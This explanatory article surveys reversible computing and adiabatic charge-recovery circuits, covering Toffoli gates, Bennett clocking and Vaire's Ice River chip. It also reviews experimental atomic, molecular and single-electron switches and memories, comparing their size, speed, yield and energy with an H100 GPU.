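A Toffoli gate takes three bits, A, B and C, and flips C only when A and B are both 1. Its eight possible inputs produce eight different outputs, so the gate loses no information. A second Toffoli gate undoes the first, because flipping C twice restores it. If C starts at 1, the third output is NOT (A AND B), and that operation is enough to build any logic circuit.

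According to Data Center Dynamics, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, then at MIT, proposed in 1982 that colliding billiard balls could carry out reversible logic. Where a ball left a box would depend on which other balls had entered. The scheme needs perfect alignment and no friction, so it illustrates the principle but isn't a practical design.

### Computing, copying and uncomputing

Each AND computed with a Toffoli gate needs a fresh bit set to 0 and keeps its inputs, so intermediate results pile up, as Landauer feared. Yves Lecerf in 1963 and Charles Bennett in 1973 realised that a machine could clear these results by running backwards.

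In Bennett's method, the machine computes the answer, copies it to blank memory and then reverses the whole computation. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every sign that they were there.

Suppose a machine has to compute (A AND B) AND (C AND D). It starts with three blank bits, x, y and z.

1. A Toffoli gate puts A AND B into x.
2. Another puts C AND D into y.
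3. A third puts x AND y, the answer, into z.
4. Repeating step 2 returns y to 0.
5. Repeating step 1 returns x to 0.

An ordinary circuit needs three AND gates for this, while the reversible one needs five Toffoli gates and two scratch bits. The scratch bits end as known 0s, so they can be reused, and the machine has erased nothing.

For a long computation, Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps, plus the steps to copy the output. It also needs memory for everything the machine would otherwise have discarded. A program that discards one bit in each of a trillion steps would need a trillion bits of extra memory, or 125 gigabytes.

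Bennett later showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the computation into segments and saves a checkpoint of its state after each one. Before the whole computation is finished, it clears old checkpoints by reversing the segments that produced them. In the simplest version, it runs the first half, runs the second half, and reverses the first half to clear the checkpoint in the middle. It treats each half in the same way, so doubling the length of the computation triples the number of segments it must run. Dividing the computation into more parts at each level takes less time and more memory. The table shows the time and memory needed for a computation of 1,024 segments.

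| Parts at each level | Segments run, forwards or backwards | Slowdown | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,049 | 58 times | 11 |
| 4 | 16,807 | 16 times | 16 |
| 32 | 3,969 | 3.9 times | 63 |
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 times | 1,024 |

A machine that takes 58 times as many steps saves energy only if each step uses less than a 58th as much. The method also leaves the inputs in memory alongside the answer. If the machine no longer needs them, erasing them takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, as Lent and colleagues point out. The method saves energy by not erasing the intermediate results, which far outnumber the inputs in a large computation.

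### Recovering the charge on a wire

Reversible logic by itself would barely change the power use of today's chips, since even an efficient gate uses about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Nearly all of that energy goes into charging and draining wires. Engineers can recover much of it by changing the voltage gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching.

An ordinary gate connects an uncharged wire to the full supply voltage V all at once. The supply delivers CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. Half of it is stored on the wire, and the other half heats the transistor and wire. When the gate later drains the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too. Lowering the resistance doesn't reduce the heat, because it increases the current.

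*Associative Memory For Reversible Programming and Charge Recovery* explains why a slow change avoids this loss. If the supply itself rises steadily from 0 to V over a time τ, the wire's voltage follows just behind. The current is CV/τ, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is the current squared, times R, times τ:

loss ≈ (RC/τ) × CV²

Taking ten times as long therefore loses a tenth as much. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into it.

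For example, a wire that stores 10⁻¹⁶ joules at 0.65 volts, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range for a logic gate, has a capacitance of 0.47 femtofarads. With a transistor of about 10,000 ohms, RC is 4.7 picoseconds. The table also includes leakage during the ramp, at the 10 nanoamperes per transistor in Ho and colleagues' example.

| Ramp time | Heat from resistance | Leakage | Total | Saving over an abrupt switch |
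|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 times |
| 1 ns | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 13 times |
| 10 ns | 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 65 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 65 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.5 times |

Without leakage, the slower ramps would cut the energy loss by factors of 100 and 1,000. With leakage, the best ramp lasts about 0.4 nanoseconds and cuts the loss by a factor of 20. The smallest possible loss is proportional to the square root of the leakage, so a transistor that leaked a hundredth as much would allow a reduction by a factor of about 200. Getting the resistive heat down to kT ln 2 would take a ramp of 330 nanoseconds, and at four ramps per clock cycle, the circuit would run below 1 MHz.

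Adiabatic switching also depends on reversible logic. To recover the charge on a wire, the circuit must connect it to a supply that is already at the same voltage, so the circuit must still have a record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Without that record, it will sometimes connect a charged wire to a supply at zero volts, and the energy stored on the wire becomes heat.

Fully adiabatic CMOS follows two rules. A transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it, and never turn off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule can waste substantial energy, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021).

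Many practical designs don't fully follow these rules, to keep the circuit simple. They use the wire's own voltage to control the transistors that drain it, and those transistors shut off before the wire has fully drained. If 0.2 of the original 0.65 volts remains, the circuit loses about 9% of the stored energy however slowly it runs. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, calls these designs quasi-adiabatic.

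### Does controlling a switch cost energy anyway?

Zhirnov, Cavin and their co-authors argued between 2003 and 2005 that none of this could avoid the minimum energy loss of a switch, because changing a bit must release energy equal to the height of its barrier, which is at least kT ln 2. Lent and colleagues summarise the 2005 paper as also claiming that reversible schemes only move the heat to another part of the circuit.

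Lent and colleagues answered in 2006 with a detailed model of a different kind of switch. In quantum-dot cellular automata (QCA), a bit is the position of electrons within a cell, and no current flows from one cell to the next. Each cell has two mobile electrons and six dots, which are places where an electron can sit. The electrons repel each other, so they settle in opposite corners, and the two possible diagonals represent 0 and 1. When both electrons are in the middle dots, the cell is "null" and holds no bit.

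An electric field acts as the clock, gradually pushing the electrons out of the middle dots. The charges in neighbouring cells determine which diagonal the electrons move to, so a line of cells can pass a bit along. Where three lines meet, the central cell takes the value that most of them hold. Fixing one of the three inputs at 1 turns this majority gate into an OR gate.

Under the simpler clocking scheme, a wave of activity sweeps across the circuit and cells return to null behind it. Clearing a cell requires no minimum energy as long as its neighbour still holds a copy of the bit. But when the two inputs to an OR gate differ, the 0 is outvoted and disappears without a copy. Under "Bennett clocking", the clock holds the bit in every cell until the answer has left the block, then clears the cells in reverse order, so that a copy always exists. Both schemes use the same cell layout.

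Lent and colleagues calculated the heat released by a circuit running at 100 GHz in contact with warm surroundings. With the simpler clocking, the OR gate released about 0.19 eV, or ten times kT ln 2, when its inputs differed. With Bennett clocking, it released far less than kT ln 2. But Bennett clocking makes the clock cycle at least twice as long, requires more complicated clock circuits and allows only one computation at a time in each block.

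Zhirnov and Cavin (2007) argued in *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’* that moving a barrier always loses energy in proportion to the barrier's height. They reasoned that raising or lowering a barrier means moving charge, which is equivalent to charging a capacitor, and that charging always produces heat because every circuit has some resistance. They wrote that to treat resistance as a minor matter "flies in the face of physics".

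Lent's response, published alongside the comment, compared losses from resistance to friction in a heat engine and described them as "inevitable but not fundamental". Every engine has friction, but better engineering can always reduce it, whereas no engineering can beat the maximum efficiency that the second law allows.

The formula for the adiabatic loss, (RC/τ) × CV², partly supports both sides. Zhirnov and Cavin are right that the loss at a given speed is proportional to the signal's energy. But a slower ramp can make the loss as small as desired, so resistance doesn't set a minimum, and Lent is right in principle. Neither side disputed that a barrier has to be higher than kT ln 2 to hold a bit.

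Experiments also support Lent. Jun and colleagues' control test and the measurement on electrical signals erased nothing, and each used less than a hundredth of the energy of the barrier that held the bit. Both results contradict the rule that every switching releases the barrier's energy, though both tests were slow operations on single bits.

The low figures for QCA itself are calculated. Lent and colleagues describe working majority gates and shift registers (lines of cells that pass bits along) made from aluminium islands, but these operate only at very low temperatures. Their calculation covers the cells and treats the clock separately. They accept that the clock's wires and generator produce heat, but note that the generator can sit away from the densely packed cells. That would stop the chip from melting, but the generator's losses would still add to the machine's energy use.

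Lent also conceded that for transistors the necessary speeds might be "unacceptably slow for most applications". He was more hopeful about molecules, since an electron can cross some of them in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, a hundredth of a 100 GHz clock cycle. His group nevertheless later applied Bennett clocking to ordinary CMOS gates. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) used a model of 32 nm transistors to calculate a roughly tenfold saving.

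### What working chips have achieved

Engineers have built adiabatic circuits since the 1990s, when Saed Younis and Tom Knight at MIT developed a form of CMOS that recovers its charge. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) reports that simulations of such circuits showed energy savings of around ten times, while measurements of a 130 nm logic family by Amirante and colleagues showed savings of about five times.

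A later 130 nm test chip, Boost Logic, combined charge recovery with on-chip coils. According to *Energy-Efficient GHz-Class Charge-Recovery Logic*, chains of its gates worked at up to 1.3 GHz and recovered 60% of their charge at 850 MHz. A simulated multiplier in the same technology used a fifth of the energy of an efficient CMOS version but took three times as long to produce each result.

Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT prototypes, continued the research at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where his main contribution was circuit design. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes a logic family that obeys both adiabatic rules. Each clock cycle takes at least eight ramps, so a one-nanosecond ramp would limit the clock to 125 MHz. The logic family is a design, and its energy savings are predictions.

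Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a company founded in London in 2021. Its first test chip, Ice River, uses a 22 nm process and contains simple reversible circuits and a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator supplies the gradually changing voltage and recovers the charge. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply of this kind.

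Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports Vaire's measurements at a data rate of 500 MHz. A conventional driver, which switches its voltage abruptly, used 1.77 times as much energy as Vaire's resonator when driving a bank of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much when driving an adder. The article's heading misstates the first figure as "177 fold". The adder result is a 29% energy saving, which matches the roughly 30% that Science News reports from a test in August 2025.

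Vaire had earlier hoped for more. Its simulations predicted a factor of two, and in May 2025 the company said initial tests suggested it could halve the electricity used for many computations. Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that no one had independently verified this claim.

The comparison includes the resonator, which many studies of adiabatic logic leave out. But it compares a slow-ramped circuit with the same kind of circuit driven abruptly, not with the best conventional adder. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". A second chip is meant to compete on power, speed and area.

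| Circuit | Process | Clock or data rate | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amirante and colleagues' logic | 130 nm | not given | about 5 times less energy | measured |
| Boost Logic | 130 nm | 850 MHz | 60% of charge recovered | measured |
| Ice River, capacitor bank | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.77 times less energy | measured by Vaire |
| Ice River, adder | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.41 times less energy | measured by Vaire |
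| Hänninen and colleagues' gates | 32 nm | not given | about 10 times less energy | modelled |

Simulations of newer transistors give gains in the same range. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, simulated a quasi-adiabatic design in TSMC's 16 nm process. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than CMOS, and an adder up to 5.3 times less. A triangular supply voltage worked best, probably because it has no flat sections, so each ramp lasts as long as the clock allows. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) reports a similar maximum saving, about five times, but only at reduced clock rates and higher voltages.

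These gains are much smaller than the estimates of up to 4,000 times that FirstPrinciples cites for reversible chips. Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Erik DeBenedictis, a computer engineer who has written papers with Frank, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still has "a challenge ahead".

### Clock supplies, wiring and speed

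An adiabatic circuit can't save more energy than its clock supply recovers. If the supply is a resonator, its losses depend on its quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses in each cycle. A resonator that swings the voltage on a capacitance C between 0 and V loses about (π/4) × CV²/Q per cycle, while an ordinary gate that charges and drains the same capacitance loses CV². Even with logic that lost no energy, the circuit could therefore reduce the loss by a factor of at most about 1.3Q.

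Coils made on a chip typically have a Q of around 10, which would limit the energy saving to a factor of about 13. A factor of 1,000 would need a Q of nearly 800. Frank has explored tiny mechanical resonators as one way to reach it. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes coils that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. In its results, the logic and the resistors that steady the clock lose about a thirtieth of the energy that enters the circuit, and the rest is reused in the next cycle.

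The clock signal also has to reach every gate without much distortion. Conventional chips spread the clock through chains of amplifying gates, but those gates would waste the energy the resonator is meant to save. Ice River uses only passive wires, which distort the signal over long distances. The load on the resonator can also change with the data, which disturbs its oscillation. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires with opposite values, which helps keep the load steady but requires more wiring.

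The energy figures in *RENESIS* exclude the energy used to generate and distribute the clock. The paper also warns that an energy saving means little unless the speed is stated, since any adiabatic circuit shows a larger saving when it runs more slowly.

Reversible chips are also harder to design. The software that lays out ordinary chips doesn't handle resonators and reversible logic together, so Vaire's engineers designed much of Ice River by hand. *RENESIS* converts conventional circuit descriptions into adiabatic ones automatically, but the converted circuits need extra gates to uncompute their intermediate results. Vaire plans to hide the reversible parts inside the chip so that programmers can use existing software.

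Leakage is another obstacle. Cooling reduces it, and Frank told Data Center Dynamics that the first commercial use of adiabatic CMOS may be in the control circuits of quantum computers, which already operate at very low temperatures.

The loss of speed matters less if a chip can use more transistors. Extra density doesn't help conventional switches once heat is the limit, but it can help adiabatic ones, because halving their clock rate halves the energy per operation and so cuts the heat from each switch to a quarter. A chip could then run four times as many switches at half the speed, doing twice as much work per second for the same heat. Leakage would eventually end this gain.

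Frank suggests using the transistors that chips now keep switched off to avoid overheating, but their number is limited, and any silicon beyond them costs extra money. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, likewise told Science News that packing adiabatic chips closer together can make up for their slow speed but raises the cost.

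## Which atomic and molecular switches have been built, and how well do they work?

Adiabatic circuits still use ordinary transistors. Researchers have also tried to replace the transistor with a switch made of a few atoms, a single molecule or one electron. Several of these switches work, and some circuits made from them are hundreds of times smaller in area than transistor circuits that do the same job. But a switch must do more than change state to be useful in a computer.

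The H100 provides a standard for comparison, with 80 billion transistors running in a warm server on a clock cycle of 0.55 nanoseconds. Each switch also has to supply the current that operates the next one. Charging a micrometre of chip wire to 0.65 volts takes about 800 electrons, so a switch that passes little current is slow even if it changes state quickly. Switches also need to be durable, because if a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, each one switches on average 183 million times a second, or nearly 6 × 10¹⁵ times a year.

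A switch's on/off ratio is the current it passes when on divided by the current it leaks when off. A transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms when on passes 65 microamperes at 0.65 volts. If it runs at the H100's clock speed, switches once every ten cycles and uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time, a leakage of 28 nanoamperes wastes as much energy as the switching uses. Logic at that speed therefore needs an on/off ratio of at least 2,300, and preferably ten or a hundred times more.

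### Circuits built one atom at a time

The oldest of these devices rely on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface. Electrons tunnel across the gap, and the current shows where individual atoms are. The tip can also move those atoms. According to Innovations Report's *Bridging the nanoscale gap*, Donald Eigler and colleagues at IBM introduced the idea of an atomic switch in 1991. In their switch, a voltage pulse moved a single xenon atom between a nickel surface and the tip.

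IBM researchers Heinrich, Lutz and colleagues later built logic gates from carbon monoxide molecules on copper, described in *Molecule Cascades* (2002). They arranged the molecules so that when one hopped to a neighbouring site, about a quarter of a nanometre away, it made the next one unstable, and the motion spread like a row of falling dominoes. A fallen row represented 1 and a standing row 0. Where two rows met, the arrangement of molecules determined whether the cascade continued only if both rows had fallen (an AND gate) or if either had (an OR gate).

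Their largest circuit sorted three bits and measured 12 by 17 nm, or 204 nm², not counting the microscope. A standard design for a three-bit sorter uses three AND gates and three OR gates, which take 36 transistors. At the density of IBM's nanostack, those transistors would cover about 54,000 nm², about 260 times the area of the molecular circuit.

However, the circuit could run only once before the microscope had to put every molecule back. It also worked only at a few kelvin, because warming it would make the molecules hop without being pushed. Below 6 K the rate of hopping didn't depend on temperature, which shows that whole molecules were tunnelling. They could do so despite their mass because the distance was so short.

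Later work of this kind mostly produced memory, which doesn't need one part to drive another. Kalff and colleagues at Delft stored 8,000 bits in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper (*A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, 2016). Each bit took up about 1.3 nm² and was stable at 77 K, but the microscope still had to write and read them.

In the phosphorus-atom transistor, the moving part is an electron. Fuechsle, Miwa and colleagues (2012), in *A single-atom transistor*, covered a silicon surface with hydrogen and used a scanning tunneling microscope to remove hydrogen atoms at chosen spots. Phosphine gas stuck only to the bare silicon and left phosphorus behind. They then grew more silicon on top. This method placed one phosphorus atom, to within one position in the crystal, between a source and a drain about 20 nm apart.

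A single phosphorus atom in silicon served as the island of a single-electron transistor. Its charging energy was about 0.047 eV, which is more than 130 kT at 4 K but only 1.8 kT at room temperature, far too little to block electrons. A different fabrication method would not raise the charging energy much, because that energy depends on how strongly phosphorus binds electrons in silicon.

The Australian group behind this device, led by Michelle Simmons, has since used the method mainly to make quantum bits. In 2019 it demonstrated an operation between two of them that took 0.8 nanoseconds. These quantum bits have to be cold anyway, so the low temperature is less of a drawback.

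Huff, Labidi and colleagues (2018), in *Binary atomic silicon logic*, used the positions of electrons as bits. They removed single hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, each time leaving a silicon atom with a dangling bond, an unpaired bond that can hold an electron. Two nearby dangling bonds shared one movable electron, which represented 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Electrons in neighbouring pairs repel each other, so a row of pairs passed a bit along, as a line of quantum-dot cells does. Three rows meeting at a point made an OR gate smaller than 30 nm². An ordinary OR gate made from six nanostack transistors would take up about 9,000 nm².

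The group tested the gate at a few kelvin, using the microscope to set the inputs by adding or removing nearby charges and to read the output. They didn't demonstrate a clock or a connection to ordinary wires. That year, the same Alberta laboratory also reported a 192-bit memory that was made from the same kind of surface and was stable at room temperature. A stable structure is easier to achieve than a stable signal because hydrogen atoms bind to silicon far more strongly than a pair of dangling bonds holds its electron on one side. Researchers have since designed larger dangling-bond circuits, mostly in simulation.

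### Single molecules between electrodes

Chemists can make huge numbers of identical molecules, which would solve the problem of variation between switches, but the molecules are hard to connect to wires. A working junction needs electrodes less than 3 nm apart (Nanowerk, 2026). One method drives current through a thin wire until its atoms move and leave a gap. Another repeatedly breaks and remakes a contact to collect statistics on many junctions.

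In 2000 a group in Berkeley made a transistor from a single molecule of 60 carbon atoms, but it worked only at very low temperatures. Performance has improved a great deal since. *Quantum interference enhances the performance of single-molecule transistors* (Chen, Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes a transistor with a zinc porphyrin molecule attached to graphene electrodes. An electron can take two routes through the molecule, and at some gate voltages its waves along the two routes cancel, which suppresses the current that would otherwise leak through by tunnelling.

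The transistor's on/off ratio was above 10,000, high enough for logic at the H100's speed. Its demonstrated operating frequency was just over 7 kHz, about 260,000 times slower than the H100's clock. It worked for more than 100,000 cycles, but 100,000 cycles would take only about 14 seconds at that frequency.

Monitor.hr's *Manji od makova zrna* describes a newer Chinese transistor about 1 nm across, made from a nickel compound between gold electrodes. It conducts at 0.2 volts. When the molecule gains an electron, ions from the surrounding solution neutralise its charge and it pairs with another molecule, which cuts the conductance about 700-fold. At the H100's speed and energy per switching, a ratio of 700 would make leakage use more than three times as much energy as switching. The switch also depends on ions moving through a liquid, which would be hard to build into a solid chip.

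A group at the Weizmann Institute made a switch from a single spiral-shaped molecule between two gold tips in a cooled vacuum chamber. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists create a molecular Archimedes screw that turns electric current into rotation* reports that the current made the molecule rotate, and that above a threshold voltage the current rose up to a hundredfold. The group's calculations suggest that above this voltage the molecule turns continuously and passes through positions that conduct better.

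Moving the gold tips by less than 0.1 nm changed the threshold voltage, which let the researchers tune the molecule. On a chip, this sensitivity would be a serious problem, because two switches would turn on at different voltages unless their contacts matched to within a fraction of an atom's width.

### Switches that respond to light

In *Covalently bonded single-molecule junctions with stable and reversible photoswitched conductivity* (2016), Jia, Migliore and colleagues bonded single diarylethene molecules between graphene electrodes. Light of one colour closes a ring of atoms in the molecule, which makes it conduct, and light of another colour opens the ring. The junctions worked at room temperature with an on/off ratio of about 100. The group reported 46 devices, more than 100 cycles of switching by light and stability for over a year. This is unusually good evidence for a single-molecule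 device, but switches in a computer must survive far more than 100 cycles.

Other light-driven molecules do logic without wires. Ciupa (2026), in *Assembling a molecular computer*, traces them to an AND gate that de Silva and colleagues made in 1993. Their molecule glows only if both hydrogen ions and sodium ions are present. The inputs are chemicals and the output is light, so one gate can't operate the next. Chemists have since made gates that use light for both input and output. In 2011 Andréasson and colleagues reported a molecule that could perform up to 14 logic functions, including a half-adder, which adds two bits.

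Ciupa judges these systems by whether their gates can pass outputs to one another, attach to a surface, give clean signals, work with existing electronics and be cheap to make. No type of molecule meets all five conditions, though two systems meet four. His review counts the half-adder as an example of linked gates, which is generous because its XOR and AND gates take the same inputs and neither receives the other's output. The review lists switching times in milliseconds for some of the leading molecules, millions of times slower than a transistor, and many of the gates work only in solution.

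The wavelength of light also limits how few molecules a beam can switch at once. Ordinary lenses can't focus 365 nm ultraviolet light to a spot much smaller than 180 nm across, and a square that wide has room for about 32,000 molecules of one square nanometre each. Electrodes can address smaller areas, so a dense chip would probably need them even if light did the switching.

A photon at that wavelength carries about 131 kT, or 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is well below the 10⁻¹⁶ joules that an efficient logic gate uses. But most photons pass a single molecule without being absorbed, so switching it takes much more energy than one photon carries.

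Light can also change the contact instead of the molecule. Hamase, Homma and colleagues (2025), in *Optical atomic switch utilizing a molecular junction*, found that light raised the conductance of every type of molecular junction they tested. They attribute this to metal atoms moving and changing how strongly the molecule connects to the electrodes. Rigid and flexible molecules responded differently. Innovations Report's *Using light to precisely control single-molecule devices* describes related work by Latha Venkataraman's group at Columbia University. The group regards making good contacts between metal electrodes and carbon materials as a major challenge, and one proposed answer is to use molecules that already contain a metal atom.

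### Making contact with many molecules at once

Most single-molecule experiments break a metal wire by bending or stretching it. Aiba, Buerkle and colleagues point out in *Redox-Induced Atomic Switch as Platform for Molecular Electronics Devices* (2025) that this requires large moving parts for each junction, which prevents anyone from putting many junctions on a chip. They replaced the moving parts with an atomic switch controlled only by voltage.

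One switch has a layer of tantalum oxide between silver and platinum electrodes. At about 0.3 volts, silver ions move into the oxide and form a filament, in places only an atom wide, that connects the electrodes. Applying about −0.3 volts breaks the filament. When the oxide contains acetylene gas, a molecule can enter the gap just after the break and carry current across it. This molecular state lasts about 0.3 seconds before the junction breaks.

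To check that a molecule was in the gap, the group cooled the device to 20 K and measured how electrons lost energy to vibrations as they crossed. They collected more than 10,000 spectra. At low conductance, two vibrations, at 0.078 and 0.206 eV, were close to the 0.071 and 0.203 eV they calculated for trapped acetylene. A third, at 0.345 eV, was well below the calculated 0.394 eV, which they attribute to simplifications in the model. Similar measurements at high conductance showed only the vibrations of silver and tantalum atoms.

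Satoshi Kaneko, one of the researchers, said in a Science Tokyo statement that the method "eliminates the need for mechanical manipulation of electrodes" and allows junctions to be built in parallel. The 2025 experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It ran in a vacuum chamber supplied with acetylene, and a molecule that stays in place for a third of a second can't store data or do logic for long. The group demonstrated a method for wiring molecules, but a lasting switch would need a molecule that binds more strongly.

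The junctions also pass little current. A single quantum channel conducts at most 2e²/h, which corresponds to a resistance of 12,900 ohms. The acetylene junctions conducted between a thousandth and a tenth as much, so their resistance was between 129,000 and 13 million ohms. Charging a micrometre of wire through one of them would take roughly 0.03 to 3 nanoseconds, compared with about 0.002 nanoseconds through a 10,000-ohm transistor. Many molecules side by side would carry more current but take up more area.

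MIT researchers have made molecular devices in much larger numbers. Niroui, Saravanapavanantham and colleagues had earlier used an electric field to pull gold nanorods onto a layer of molecules on very smooth gold, where the rods served as top contacts (*Precise Fabrication of Uniform Molecular Gaps for Active Nanoscale Devices*, 2020). The gaps were uniform and narrower than 5 nm, but each rod had to be steered into place.

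The method announced in August 2026 makes the metal parts first, with ordinary chip-making processes, and leaves a gap between two electrodes. According to MIT Chemistry's *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices*, a solution then coats the electrodes with molecules, and as it dries, the liquid's surface forces pull the top electrode down onto the layer. The attraction between the two surfaces then holds them together. Because the molecules are added after the harsh manufacturing steps, those steps don't damage them.

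The group made more than 1,000 devices with molecular layers less than 1 nm thick. On average, 96% of them worked, and they ran for tens of thousands of electrical cycles without degrading. *Молекулярные слои тоньше нанометра превратили в работающие электронные устройства* (2026) gives the best yield as 99% and the endurance as 100,000 measurement cycles. It also reports that an array of molecular memory devices multiplied a vector by a matrix, the main operation in neural networks. In such an array, each device sits where two wires cross. Its conductance represents a number in the matrix, the voltage on one wire represents an input, and the currents flowing into the other wire add up to the answer.

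A yield of 96% is very good for molecules but very poor for chips. If each device has a 96% chance of working, a circuit of 100 devices has a 1.7% chance of having no defects. At 99% per device, that chance is 37%. An H100 with 96% working transistors would have more than 3 billion faulty ones. Memory arrays can avoid bad cells, and neural networks tolerate some errors, so this sort of array is a sensible first use. An endurance of 100,000 cycles is enough for data that rarely changes, but an average H100 transistor would go through that many in about half a millisecond.

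Only the thickness of these devices is on the molecular scale. The electrodes need enough area for their attraction to each other to hold the device closed, so each device contains many molecules.

Other groups use chemistry to position the components. Fruhman, Astier and colleagues (2021) note in *High-yield parallel fabrication of quantum-dot monolayer single-electron devices displaying Coulomb staircase* that it is difficult to print identical devices near atomic size, while chemistry easily produces identical molecules and very similar nanoparticles. They put graphene contacts on a single layer of nanoparticles and found that the current rose in steps as each extra electron fitted onto a particle. Other researchers have used folded DNA to position a single metal-containing molecule between two metal particles. These methods help with placement, but each junction still needs a wire.

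### One electron per bit

A flash memory cell is a transistor with an extra conducting layer, the floating gate, surrounded by insulation. *Two-Dimensional Materials, the Ultimate Solution for Future Electronics and Very-Large-Scale Integrated Circuits* explains that a high voltage on the control gate makes electrons tunnel into this layer. Their charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and a circuit reads the bit by checking that voltage. The electrons stay in the floating gate when the power is off.

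In the 1980s, researchers began to consider storing a bit with a single electron. A silicon memory demonstrated in 1997 shifted its turn-on voltage by only about 55 millivolts per electron and held its state for about 5 seconds (江庆龄, 2026, *一电子、一比特”，单电子存储器来了！*). The small shift and short retention discouraged most of the field. A later silicon nanowire transistor trapped a chosen electron at room temperature for only about 10 milliseconds.

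In July 2026 a group at Fudan University reported a memory called Guiyi ("return to one") in *Science*. Its gate is about 20 nm long. At 27 °C its turn-on voltage moved in steps of about 0.5 volts as electrons entered or left one by one. The states stayed stable throughout the 5,000 seconds that the group measured them directly.

A single electron with charge e shifts the turn-on voltage by e/C, where C is the capacitance between the control gate and the storage layer. A shift of 55 millivolts corresponds to a capacitance of 2.9 attofarads (an attofarad is 10⁻¹⁸ farads), and a shift of 0.5 volts to 0.32 attofarads. About 1.6 nm of ordinary chip wire has the smaller capacitance, so any nearby metal can swamp the signal.

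To reduce stray capacitance at the edges, the Fudan group made the source, channel and drain from one flat sheet of graphene and moved the metal electrodes well away from the channel. In their simulations, this capacitance fell to about 2.4% of the total. A memory cell with a 20 nm gate is larger than 20 nm because the signal depends on keeping the much larger contacts at a distance.

An insulating barrier holds the electron in place, so the storage layer can be larger than the island of a single-electron transistor, which has to block current by charging energy alone. The group tested Guiyi for 5,000 seconds, but flash memory usually has to keep data for about ten years, which is 63,000 times longer. If heat is what frees the electron, a barrier that held it for an average of 5,000 seconds would have to be about 11 kT, or 0.29 eV, higher to hold it for ten years. Guiyi may already keep data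 for longer than 5,000 seconds, but no one has shown that it can do so for years.

Storing a bit in Guiyi with a single electron would not by itself save much energy, because most of the energy used to read or write a cell goes into charging the wires that lead to it. At 0.65 volts, charging 100 micrometres of wire takes about 80,000 electrons, whether the cell holds one electron or 500. Zhou Peng, one of the group's leaders, says the energy needed will fall enormously because a bit will take one electron instead of 200,000, but the larger number is for DRAM, the main working memory of computers. A bit in 3D flash, which is closer to what Guiyi would replace, takes 100 to 500 electrons. Guiyi could still save energy if it allowed lower voltages or shorter wires.

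The group has also not shown single-electron storage and high speed in the same device. Its 400-picosecond flash memory of 2025, called PoX, is a different design. Guiyi is a candidate for memory but not for logic, because graphene has no band gap and so a plain graphene channel never turns fully off.

Guiyi exists as individual devices. The group plans to start a company to build prototype chips holding from ten to more than a hundred megabits, and Zhou expects the technology to start reaching products in three to five years. A current flash chip can hold a terabit, about 10,000 times as much as a hundred-megabit prototype. In Live Science's *New 2D memory device stores data on just a single electron*, Andrew Humphris of the University of Bristol warns that the difficulty will be producing such devices reliably and economically. He notes that extreme ultraviolet printing took more than two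 decades to go from the laboratory to commercial production.

### Transistors and memories that are thin or short in one direction

Some experimental transistors reach atomic size in only one dimension. Researchers at Peking University have made a ferroelectric transistor with a gate 1 nm long. Its ferroelectric layer keeps its polarisation without power, so the transistor can store a bit. The whole transistor is larger than its gate, as is Berkeley Lab's transistor with a 1 nm gate.

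Transistors with channels one molecule thick have progressed much further than single-molecule switches, because manufacturers can make the material in sheets and pattern it with familiar tools. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*, published by a Fudan group in April 2025, describes a processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors, all n-type.

CMOS needs both n-type and p-type transistors. In *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025), Ghosh and colleagues at Penn State built a computer from over 1,000 n-type molybdenum disulfide transistors and over 1,000 p-type tungsten diselenide transistors. It ran at up to 25 kHz, about 73,000 times slower than the H100. The features on these chips are around a micrometre or larger, far bigger than those on current silicon chips. The chips show that atom-thin materials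 can form complete computers whose switches drive one another, which no single-molecule switch has done, but they don't show that such computers can be small.

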